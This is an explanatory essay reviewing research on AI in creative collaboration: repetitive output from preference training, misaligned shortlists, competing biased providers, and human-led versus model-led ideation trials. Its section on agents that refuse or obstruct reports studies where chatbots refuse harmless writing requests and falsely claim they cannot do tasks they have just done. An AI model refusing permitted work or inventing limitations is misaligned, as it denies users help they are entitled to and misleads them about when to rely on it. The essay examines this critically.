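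The second test replaced the fixed melodies with an agent that improvised a melody. The imitation-only model scored best on both measures. Wu, Brade and colleagues attribute this to the partner, which had learned to fit its melody to the chords, so the imitation-only model seldom had to recover from a mistake. When the model played with people, its fit was the lowest of the three systems tested, so a developer who had relied on the simulated partner would have chosen the wrong agent.

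In the third test, 12 experienced musicians played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. They played a set melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions. It scored significantly higher than ReaLchords for adapting quickly and for giving the musician control, but not for how well the harmony matched the melody.

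None of the questions covered variety or enjoyment, so the evidence that repetition bored people comes from interviews. The comparison also doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, because GAPT had an entropy bonus and had trained on three collections of songs, while the researchers' version of ReaLchords had no bonus and had trained on one. Nobody played with the version of GAPT that lacked only the realism reward. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the discriminator restores variety, and the live test is better evidence that musicians liked the complete system.

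Realism is still a proxy, because the discriminator rewards chord sequences that resemble its collections of pop and folk songs, whatever this songwriter wants. If she is looking for harmony that such songs rarely use, the rewards for fit and realism may both steer the agent away from it. Newer systems such as *LiveBand* (2026) generate the accompaniment's sound directly, but *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) still lists coherent but repetitive output as a problem that reinforcement learning creates for live playing.

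### Are language models repetitive too?

A songwriter who asks a language model for lyrics may also keep getting the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. For the 25 models described in detail, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82.

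These numbers are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead used responses that answered the same request with different ideas. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

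Neither study establishes that models are less varied than people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the responses used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a crowd of human writers might do the same. The researchers tried to collect human responses online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Does preference training cause the loss?

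Jiang and colleagues left the cause of the similarity to future research. Finding it requires comparing a model at different stages of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes this comparison with Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from every stage. The main stages were imitation of example responses, preference training (which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones) and reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in variety of meaning, as a percentage of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

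| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training clearly reduced variety in the Instruct version, but imitation had already reduced it more. The Think version lost much of its variety early, perhaps because it had imitated only two other models. Instruct started from Think's first stage and regained some variety by imitating a wider range of sources. Other versions went straight from the original model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of its variety on average. But their rewards didn't cover creative writing and their stories were no better than the original model's, so this doesn't show that rewarding stories would be harmless.

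On creative writing, the original model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, as measured by the Vendi score, while the finished Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6. But another language model preferred the finished models' stories to the original's more than 97% of the time. As with ReaLchords, training improved the typical result but reduced variety.

Other research finds the loss of variety at different stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which imitation training preserved variety and preference training reduced it. It also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stock story, about a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its later training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than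 the texts they are meant to match, and that imitation training can correct both too much and too little variety. Preference training is therefore one of several causes, and its effect depends on the data and on how much variety remains after earlier stages.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people's tendency to favour familiar text is one reason preferences would narrow a model's output. In 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The study measured typicality by the probability an untuned language model assigned to each response. If α is the strength of this bias and β is the weight of the drift penalty, the best policy raises the original probability of each equally good response to the power 1 + α/β, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model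 originally chooses between two equally good endings 60% and 40% of the time. If α is twice β, training changes this to 77% and 23%.

The calculation shows how a small bias can grow, but the data are less conclusive about the bias itself. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, so the raters may sometimes have preferred a response because it was better written rather than because it was more familiar.

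Preference training can also make a model produce the majority's choice far more often than the size of the majority would justify, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves. Suppose nine songwriters in ten prefer familiar harmony. The standard method turns this into a reward difference of log 9. If β is 0.5 and the reference model assigns both kinds of harmony equal probability, the best policy produces familiar harmony about 99% of the time.

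Users can recover some variety by changing what they ask for. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, asking for several responses with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method worked no better than asking for all the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewordings such as telling the model to avoid clichés. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

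Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning, not asking it for more variety. A songwriter can ask for ten versions of a line and choose the strangest, but she can't do that with a chord in the middle of a take. An AI accompanist playing live therefore depends more on the variety its training has preserved.

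## Can an agent with different preferences be the better partner?

An accompanist that keeps returning to two safe chords differs from the songwriter in a way that doesn't help her song, but other differences can help. Suppose she asks an agent to narrow ten draft choruses down to two. She has a favourite, but late at night she sometimes mistakes a flashier draft for it. An agent that ranks the drafts exactly as she does may well give her those two to choose between.

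Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of choice in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*. In their model, an algorithm ranks a set of options and shows the top few to a person, who picks one. The person has a true ranking but sometimes acts as if two options were swapped. The algorithm may also make random errors, but it counts as misaligned only if its true ranking differs from hers.

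### A shortlist that prevents mistakes

In one example, Alice chooses between three routes, x1, x2 and x3. She ranks them in that order, and only x1 has any value to her. One time in ten she wrongly puts x2 above x1, but she never confuses x1 with x3. The algorithm makes no errors and shows her two of the three routes.

| Shortlist | How often Alice picks x1 |
|---|---|
| x1 and x2 (aligned) | 90% |
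| x1 and x3 (misaligned) | 100% |
| x2 and x3 (misaligned) | 0% |

Alice would also pick x1 90% of the time without any help, so the aligned shortlist is useless to her. It removes only the route she would never have taken. An algorithm that prefers x3 to x2 removes x2, the cause of her mistakes. The last shortlist leaves out the only route she values, so even perfect judgement wouldn't help her.

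Song and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing two algorithms whose rankings are identical except that the misaligned one swaps a pair of options. The person does better with the misaligned algorithm if both options are among the least valuable to her, and worse if one of them is her most valuable option. The swap can help because it makes the better option of the pair less likely to reach the shortlist and the worse one more likely, and the worse option distracts her less from the rest of the list. When only her favourite has any value, the best algorithm also ranks it first but reverses her ranking of the other options.

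Few creative choices are all-or-nothing. Suppose the best chorus is worth 10 to the songwriter, the second 5 and the third nothing. An aligned agent shows her the best and second, and she picks the wrong one 10% of the time. A misaligned agent shows her the best and third, and she picks the wrong one only 2% of the time. She loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average with the aligned shortlist and 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 with the misaligned one, so the misaligned shortlist is better. But if the second chorus were worth 9, her average loss with the aligned shortlist would be only 0.1. The aligned shortlist is also better if she is so tired that she picks at random, since she then loses 2.5 on average instead of 5. For two standard models of human error, Song and colleagues also find that misalignment tends to hurt when the two options the agent swaps are both nearly the best, or when the person's judgement is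 very poor. It can help when one option is far better than both and the person can usually recognize it.

The proof assumes that larger departures from a true ranking are less likely and that the order of the shortlist doesn't influence the person, which the researchers admit is almost certainly false in practice. The person also chooses once, from finished options, and her favourite exists before she sees the list. A developer who wanted to build a helpfully misaligned agent would have to know which chorus the songwriter likes best, and an agent with that knowledge could just show her that one. The result is more useful as a warning that, of two imperfect agents, the one whose ranking is closer to hers won't necessarily help her more.

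### One shortlist for everyone

A company usually offers the same agent to people with different tastes. Song and colleagues say that an algorithm achieves "uplift" if every type of user does better with it than alone. Showing exactly the users' favourites achieves uplift if each user values only her own favourite and the shortlist has room for all of them while still leaving something out. Each user then finds her favourite among fewer wrong options.

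The difficulty starts when users have more favourites than the agent can offer. Suppose there are ten choruses, three types of user with three different favourites, and an agent that can offer only two choruses. Each user finds her favourite half the time when choosing alone, and 90% of the time when choosing from a pair that includes it. Any fixed pair leaves at least one type with no chance of finding her favourite. But if the agent picks two of the three favourites at random, each user's favourite appears two times in three, so she finds it 60% of the time, which is better than choosing alone. Song and colleagues prove that in some such cases a noisier algorithm achieves uplift and a more accurate one doesn't. They also prove that working out whether any algorithm can achieve uplift is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

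Maximizing users' total satisfaction is a different aim, and it can leave some of them worse off. If 99% of users share one taste, the algorithm with the highest total will serve them at the expense of the other 1%. The researchers also designed three-item menus for people whose real rankings of five kinds of sushi came from a survey, and added simulated errors to their choices. Beyond a certain point, making the simulated diners more accurate reduced the share of them that any single menu helped. Similarly, a songwriter who already knows exactly what she wants has little to gain from a shortlist designed for a crowd.

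### Several agents with different biases

The songwriter could instead use several agents and hope that their biases cancel out. Collina, Goel and colleagues prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026) that this can work almost as well as using one perfectly aligned agent, if the companies compete for influence over her and their aims meet a certain condition.

Their example is a doctor who consults medical models from several drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better treatment, other things being equal, but also wants doctors to prescribe its own drugs. Every drug has a single manufacturer, so one company's gain is its rivals' loss. If all the relevant companies take part, their biases cancel out, so the average of their aims is the same as the doctor's.

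To state the condition exactly, let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider i. All values lie between 0 and 1. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, a constant c and an error ε such that, for every action and every possible set of facts:

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

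Some weighted combination of the providers' aims must therefore match the user's to within ε, apart from a constant. No single provider's aims have to be close to hers, and she doesn't need to know the weights.

In the simplest version of the game, each provider fixes how its model will converse, and the user tests them all and adopts the one that serves her best. At any Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own model, her expected result is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give her. If she were getting less, any provider could get her to adopt its model by releasing the aligned one. Since no provider gains by doing so, the aligned model's results must be no better for any of them than the present results, and so no better by the weighted average of their aims. This average is within ε of her own aims, so she couldn't gain more than 2ε from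 the aligned model, which contradicts the assumption that she was getting less.

Suppose two music companies both want the songwriter to write a good song, but each adds 0.2 to its score for a chorus that uses its own sound library and subtracts 0.2 for one that uses its rival's. With equal weights, these biases cancel and ε is 0. If both companies instead add 0.2 for any familiar chorus, no choice of weights can remove the bias. The best value for c is −0.1, which leaves an error of 0.1, so the guarantee falls by 0.2, the full size of the bias.

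Consulting several biased models isn't enough if their makers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who values a correct verdict at 2 and a wrong one at 1, when the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer an acquittal, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. But each plans as if the judge will listen to nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway at those odds. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent, and half the time when the defendant is guilty. The judge then gets an average of 5/3, while full information would give 2. A songwriter who uses three AI tools separately could be in the same position.

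### Do creative tools differ enough?

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on ethical judgements, film ratings and opinion surveys, but not on creative tools. They gave one language model 100 versions of a prompt, each a different attempt to capture the same person's judgement. On ethical questions, the best weighted blend of the 100 had about half the error of the best single version, and on films about a quarter. This supports the idea that a blend can match a person better than any of its parts. But these figures are average squared errors, whereas the guarantee depends on the largest error over all possible outcomes.

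For creative work, the nearest evidence is about what models produce. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten language models with stories people had written on an online forum, a human comparison that the "artificial hivemind" studies lacked. The models' stories were consistently more similar to each other than the people's, and neither negative prompts nor more randomness made them much more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts could make single ideas more novel, but ideas from different companies' models remained similar in meaning.

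Similar output doesn't prove similar preferences, since two models might both write about a river by default and still rank ten metaphors differently. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared choices instead, asking 18 models from 11 companies to pick out the most important sentences in 120 web documents that people had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document, each model or reader picked 14 sentences out of 70. Two readers agreed on 0.6 more sentences than position and length would predict, a typical pair of models on about 1.3, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 on 2.8. Pairs of models from 2026 agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024. Highlighting is a different task from songwriting, but this trend is evidence against the hope that a growing market will supply models with more varied tastes.

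Tools may differ more in how they present ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 132 of the responses listed several metaphors, and most of these lists came from five of the models. Of the 37 things the models compared time to, 26 appeared only in lists. A songwriter might therefore get more variety by switching to a tool that offers lists than by asking a second tool for its single best idea.

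This matters most to a songwriter who wants harmony that all the models avoid. If the models already match her taste, one well-aligned model would satisfy the condition alone. The proof also assumes that each provider cares what the user does even when she is using a rival's model. A drug company does, because it gains or loses from every prescription. A company that sells songwriting software probably cares much more about whether she subscribes than about which chord she chooses. Competition for subscribers might still improve its product, but this theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

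*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), a follow-up by four of the same researchers, extends the analysis to many users with different tastes. If providers can tailor their models to each user, and a version of the condition holds for each user, competition protects all of them. If everyone gets the same model, the providers may settle on models that give nobody useful information, because information that helps one user could lead another to do something the provider dislikes. Song and colleagues suggest that users might sometimes benefit from less personalization. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different kinds of users. The competition model assumes that users always make the best choice from what they learn, so they have no mistakes for a misaligned shortlist to prevent.

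### Agents that refuse or obstruct

An agent and a person can also disagree about how much of the work the agent should do. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot turns down harmless requests for help with writing. Twenty-two creative writers each brought three typical requests, one for planning, one for drafting and one for revising. The chatbot first answered the requests normally, then refused them in six styles, including a humorous one, a harshly critical one and one that began by asking why the writer wanted help. Each refusal explained why using AI was inappropriate, described what an AI supposedly couldn't do, and suggested three other activities, such as visiting a new café to look for details of setting.

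Some refusals made people reconsider. One writer, who had been ready to modify whatever the AI produced, decided to look for real experiences first. Others found the refusals merely disruptive, especially when they already knew what they wanted. One warned that a refusal at the start, when her ideas were least clear, might make her give up. Writers were more willing to accept a refusal for creative tasks than for technical ones such as checking grammar. Some took the accusation of laziness as a challenge, while others thought a tool should not make it.

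The explanations were also partly untrue, because the chatbot said it couldn't do tasks it had just done. One writer believed such a claim and concluded that the AI might mislead her on a religion she was writing about. Her caution may have been sensible, but a system that invents limitations to encourage caution makes it harder for people to know when to rely on AI.

Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, tried a milder kind of resistance on six designers. Their tool supplied ideas for products to help students, and the designers had seven minutes for each of four tasks. The tool showed complete ideas in the first task, hid every other word in the second, revealed the words slowly in the third, and gave only a cryptic metaphor in the fourth.

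The designers' reactions varied widely. One was given the image of a labyrinth and came up with a maze game. Another found the metaphors liberating: "It didn't give me the answer, so I had to make it." A third already skimmed AI text for keywords, so the missing words barely bothered her. She had the most ideas when the tool gave only metaphors. But a fourth called the obstacles "just annoying" and wanted the ideas so she could move on. A fifth coped with the earlier tasks but gave up on the metaphors.

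Kocaballi and colleagues attribute the split to differences in the designers' tolerance for ambiguity, which they had judged from interviews before the tasks. Some of the evidence for low tolerance was that a person liked using AI to avoid a blank page, which is close to the reaction that low tolerance was supposed to explain. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so the designer who gave up on the metaphors may just have been tired. The study shows that the same obstacle can help one person and hinder another, but six people are too few to estimate how common either reaction is.

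### Does difficulty build judgement?

*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, 2026) gives a deeper reason for leaving some difficulty in place. It describes a designer who sketches a layout, sees that it doesn't quite work, and learns something about the problem. Over many attempts she develops judgement, a largely tacit sense of what a work needs. If a generator gives her a finished layout, she doesn't make the small decisions that would have formed that sense. *AI as Friction for Reflection Support in Ideation* (Koch, Liao and Casiez, 2026) adds that designers work out their reasons by accepting, rejecting and reworking ideas, and need those reasons to explain an idea to a group.

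*What We Risk Losing* presents the opposing view through an "Enthusiast," who argues that working with AI involves resistance too, because a disappointing result forces the user to say more clearly what she wants. The Enthusiast adds that older tools also shaped what their users learned. A "Skeptic" answers that while some resistance teaches the user about the work, some teaches her only how to manage the system.

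That distinction counts against several of the obstacles in the experiments. Filling in every other word is mostly a puzzle about the tool, while turning a metaphor into a product is closer to design itself. The argument from judgement is a better reason for an agent to leave some decisions to the person than to put obstacles in front of decisions it has already made. An accompanist could, for example, play a bare bass line and let the songwriter find the harmony. The argument also applies more strongly to a beginner than to someone who has written songs for twenty years and wants a quick demo. The paper doesn't measure whether people who use generators end up with worse judgement, so this remains an argument rather than a finding.

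### Resistance that nobody chose

The obvious objection is that a tool is defective if it won't do what its user asks. If the accompanist goes silent in the middle of a take, the songwriter can't tell whether it is trying to teach her something or has crashed. Even if someone explains the purpose, the company has replaced her view of how she should write with its own. She still controls every word of the song, but the agent has overruled her about whether it will help.

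Defenders of friction can reply that people often dislike what is good for them. Kocaballi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the most effective measures against over-reliance got the worst ratings. In their own study, the designer who hated the obstacles most had copied the AI's complete ideas word for word. Her annoyance doesn't show whether the obstacles worked, and a company could use the defenders' reply to excuse almost any irritating feature. Neither this study nor the one on refusals measured whether the finished work improved, or whether people worked differently afterwards.

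The objection is much weaker when the user chooses the resistance. A songwriter could tell her agent not to suggest lyrics until she has written a verse herself, much as people in other games commit themselves by giving up options. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend that tools explain the purpose of any obstacle and let users switch it off, so that it is "a nudge, not a trap". They acknowledge that an easy exit may defeat the purpose. The people who rely on AI most would probably be the first to switch the obstacle off, but imposing it on them would require much better evidence that it helps.

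### Suggesting and deciding

The case for a partner with different preferences depends on who makes the final choice. Imagine an error-free algorithm that ranks Alice's routes x3, x1, x2 and shows her the top two. She would take x1 every time. If the same algorithm chose the route itself, it would take x3, which is worthless to her. When it only makes suggestions, she benefits from its unusual shortlist and can ignore its top-ranked route.

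Sentient Sketchbook suggests maps but leaves the choice to the designer. In live accompaniment the agent both suggests and chooses, so a strange preference that might be useful in a list of ideas can spoil a performance. A refusal is also a decision, though about the process rather than the song. If the agent has any say over which version is kept, its different preferences affect the decision as well as the ideas, and the pair may have to bargain.

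## What do experiments show about who should lead?

In experiments, researchers usually settle beforehand whether the person or the agent decides, which lets them compare different arrangements. Suppose the songwriter has a one-line idea for a song about a ferry. A model could expand it into a verse for her to approve, or it could ask her who is on board and why they are leaving.

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared these two ways of working in a randomized trial. They recruited adults in the United Kingdom online and analysed the results of 486. Each person had to invent one new use for a part of a car, such as a camera, a speaker or the steering wheel. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups, four of which used GPT-4.1:

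- **Model-led:** The person wrote an idea of up to ten words. The model rewrote it in one step to make it more original and useful, and the person could edit the result.
- **Suggestions:** The model offered three alternative ideas, then three ways to develop the idea further. The person did the rewriting.
- **Questions:** The model prompted alternatives with facts about what the car part could do and analogies from other fields. Once the person had chosen an idea, the model asked questions to help them develop it.
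- **Free chat:** The person could use the model however they liked, including copying its ideas.
- **No AI:** The person worked alone.

Maier and colleagues call the suggestion and question groups human-led. This slightly overstates the human role, since the model still supplied much of the raw material.

Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated every idea for originality and usefulness, and the average of their ratings was the idea's quality score. To measure variety, the researchers used a language model to turn each idea into a list of numbers, then calculated how far that list was from the average of all the other ideas in the same group. They measured felt ownership, meaning how far people regard the work as their own, by asking participants how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I have made substantial contributions to the content of the resulting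 idea". The table gives each group's average for these measures and shows how demanding people found the task.

| Group | Quality | Variety | Ownership (1–7) | Effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

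Researchers usually report such differences as an effect size, d. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If d is 0.5, the average person in the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group.

Compared with no AI, the model-led mode improved the quality of ideas by d = 0.55 and the questions improved it by d = 0.36. Suggestions (d = 0.13) and free chat (d = 0.02) made no significant difference. The question group's ideas were more varied than the model-led group's (d = 0.76), and its members felt more ownership (d = 0.57). The model-led group's ideas scored 0.15 points higher for quality, but with groups of about 100, that gap could easily be due to chance.

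In Maier and colleagues' experiment, only the question version of the human-led mode improved quality while preserving variety. People who answered questions felt less ownership than those who had no AI, by 0.4 points or about a third of a standard deviation, though the drop was much larger in the model-led group. The paper's conclusion that the human-led mode improves quality while preserving variety and ownership is therefore too broad, and too strong on ownership.

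The conversations may explain why the modes differed. The researchers read 20 from each AI group, and 90% of the people in the model-led sample had accepted the rewrite without adding anything. In the question sample, everyone developed their idea substantially or added something new. One participant had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After learning from the model that the cameras could see in low light and infrared, the participant turned the idea into a system for detecting threats.

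### Choosing is not the same as writing

In the first trial, the groups differed in the number of steps as well as in who led. The model-led group got one rewrite, while the suggestion and question groups went through two stages. The ten-word limit also applied only to the model-led group. Maier and colleagues therefore ran a second trial, in which 640 people each proposed a product for students that would cost less than £40. Everyone started with an idea of at most 15 words. In a sixth group, the model led in stages. People picked one of three ideas from the model, then chose between that idea and two further suggestions before making their own edits. This time, 320 students rated the ideas.

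Compared with no AI, questions and the one-step rewrite improved quality by almost the same amount (d = 0.49 and 0.50). The staged version improved it by 0.39, and suggestions again had almost no effect. The question group's ideas were still more varied than the one-step group's, but only by 0.39, and were not significantly more varied than the staged group's. It seems a model can do most of the writing without making people's ideas as similar as a single rewrite does.

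Ownership followed a different pattern. The question group felt more ownership than both the one-step group (d = 0.49) and the staged group (d = 1.33). The staged group had made the most choices about the model's ideas but felt the least ownership, probably because its members could end up with an idea that came entirely from the model, whereas the one-step rewrite began with the person's own idea. A painter who objected to "just approving" a face designed by AI had made a similar complaint. If the songwriter wants to feel that a song is hers, she may do better to write a verse herself than to choose from ten.

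In the second trial, suggestions led to much more varied ideas than the one-step rewrite did (d = 1.04), although they had shown no significant advantage in the first. The free-chat group's ideas were also more varied than the question group's. This may be partly because some people in free chat strayed from the task, as Maier and colleagues thought had happened in the first trial. Irrelevant ideas can make a group's ideas more varied.

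The students also rated how likely they would be to buy each product. The averages were 2.51 for the question group and 2.50 for the staged group, compared with 2.34 for people without AI and 2.24 for the one-step rewrites. Maier and colleagues report these figures only descriptively, but they are a reason for caution about the quality scores, because the rewrites that students rated highly were not the products they were most likely to buy.

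The trials can't isolate the effect of asking questions, because the question group also received analogies and facts, and any of these may have helped. Neither trial included ideas that the model produced alone, so we can't tell how much the people in the model-led groups contributed. Most of them accepted the rewrite, so they may have contributed little more than their first few words.

### Would another person be a better partner?

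A songwriter without an AI accompanist might work with a human one, so it also makes sense to compare AI partners with human ones. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, researchers at Penn State compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of a person and GPT-4o. The partners took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and writing a short story. Neither partner led, and the researchers balanced who went first.

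In an interview in *Q&A* (McAuliffe, 2026), two of the researchers explain that the human pairs thought of about 10 uses per object and the human–AI pairs about 12. The AI's ideas were around 13 words long, while people's were around three. The human–AI pairs seemed more original, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length. The apparent advantage therefore depended on how much the model wrote, although adjusting for length may also discount details that make an idea worth having.

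Variety gives clearer evidence of how the partner affected the person. Even when the researchers excluded the partners' contributions, people produced more varied ideas with another person than with the AI. Ideas became more varied during the session in both kinds of pair, but the increase was larger and more consistent in the human pairs, so a comparison of only the first few turns would have underestimated the gap.

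Lai, one of the researchers, suggests that people may have been less engaged when they worked with the AI. That would fit the model-led group in Maier and colleagues' trials, most of whom left the rewrite unchanged. But people who took turns with GPT-4o had to keep contributing, so if they disengaged, they did so despite that requirement. Taking equal turns may not give partners equal roles, either. *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (2026) gave both partners identical instructions for writing a story together, but describes people introducing new material and models expanding on it.

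BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows* describes another comparison that supports the same conclusion. Min Tang's team paired 202 university students in Germany with each other, with ChatGPT or with Google. According to PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*, the human pairs were clearly best at finding uses for a fork, and only they felt more creative afterwards. ChatGPT was no more helpful than Google. *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026) presents a platform for running more such comparisons. Two people, or a person and a language model, think of uses for an object in a shared chat, with matched instructions and a fixed time limit.

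Practice alone may not improve a human–AI pair. The University of Cambridge describes three linked studies in which pairs became more creative over successive rounds only when they refined ideas together. Yeun Joon Kim, one of the researchers, recommends guidance for both the person and the AI on how to build on each other's ideas. The question mode in Maier and colleagues' trials provided this kind of guidance. Its absence from free chat may be why free chat did so little for quality.

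### How people regard work they made with AI

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) asked people about creative work they had already done, which probably mattered more to them than inventing a use for a car speaker. Across three studies, 651 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom who used AI at least twice a week each recalled one work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. They chose the works themselves, mostly writing, art and design, so the AI tools and the time spent varied.

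People remembered feeling less authentic when they made the AI-assisted work. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average authenticity ratings were 4.95 with AI and 6.14 without it in the first study, 4.97 and 6.21 in the second, and 5.30 and 6.15 in the third. In the two studies that measured this, people also thought the AI-assisted work was a poorer reflection of who they were, and they remembered less enjoyment and interest. They reported more guilt and shame too, but this discomfort was mild. In the second study, the averages for both were below 2 out of 7 even with AI.

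These differences are large and consistent, but Carson and colleagues didn't decide who used AI for what. People may save AI for work they care less about, such as an office newsletter rather than a poem for their mother, and that work would have felt less personal anyway. The second study included 59 crafts, hobby projects and similar works made without AI, and 25 made with it. The gap in authenticity remained when the researchers allowed for effort, which rules out effort as the explanation but not the possibility that people chose AI for less personal work.

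Maier and colleagues randomly assigned people to use AI or not, which answers part of this objection. The people who used AI still felt less ownership. Ownership and authenticity aren't the same thing, but they are probably related.

Carson and colleagues also asked whether people thought their work "contains love". In the second study, the difference in perceived love statistically accounted for about 55% of the gap in authenticity, but this doesn't show which feeling caused the other. To test that in the third study, they encouraged some people to think about the passion they had put into their unassisted work, and others to think about the parts that hadn't engaged them. Neither perceived love nor authenticity changed significantly, so the causal claim remains untested.

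In the second study, people who said AI had been more central to a work felt only slightly less authentic (a correlation of −0.13, which accounts for under 2% of the variation). Carson and colleagues take this as a sign that any AI use reduces authenticity. Alternatively, a single rating of "centrality" may miss what people care about. For example, a songwriter might let an agent write the whole string arrangement without regret but resent it for changing one word of the chorus.

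### What happens across hundreds of experiments

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies, usually measured as g, which is d with a slight correction for small samples. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, nearly all about making decisions rather than creating things. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

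People and AI working together did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks. Compared with the better of the two working alone, the effect size was −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for creation. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation was not, because it was based on only 34 effect sizes and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.48. The researchers suggested that creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with routine work that a machine can do.

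Their results also depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In another, which involved detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong times. In almost all the experiments, the person made the final decision.

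Giving the better performer the last word works for detecting fake hotel reviews, because each review is either fake or not. The rule is harder to apply to a chorus, because the songwriter's own taste is part of the standard. Even if a panel preferred the agent's chorus and was right about what most listeners would enjoy, that would not show that the songwriter should use it.

The next reviews focus on generative AI. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers 28 studies of creative tasks, and *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on tasks of all kinds. For the 2026 review, AI agents running on GPT-6 models searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work.

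| Review | People with AI compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| Holzner and colleagues, 2025 | +0.27 | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | +0.53 | −0.35 |

The general pattern from 2024 therefore held with the newer technology. AI usually helps people do better than they would alone, but the combination still does worse than the better of the two working alone. The second finding is less certain than the size of the 2026 review suggests, because only 54 of its 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The hopeful result for creation tasks has not been confirmed as clearly. People and AI performed similarly on these tasks in the newer studies, but the researchers don't report that combining them beat both.

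They do report that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This comparison was exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. The result is at least consistent with the digital painters' habit of reserving some stages for themselves.

Holzner and colleagues found that the benefit varied greatly. Laypeople gained a lot from AI (g = 0.65), while people in academic and business samples showed no measurable gain. Product ideas improved (0.74), but creative writing hardly did (0.05). *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a larger synthesis of 44 studies, also found an overall improvement. Because results vary so much, an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation poorly predicts the gain for any particular person or task. None of these reviews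 compared human-led with model-led work as directly as Maier and colleagues did.

### Better stories that resemble each other

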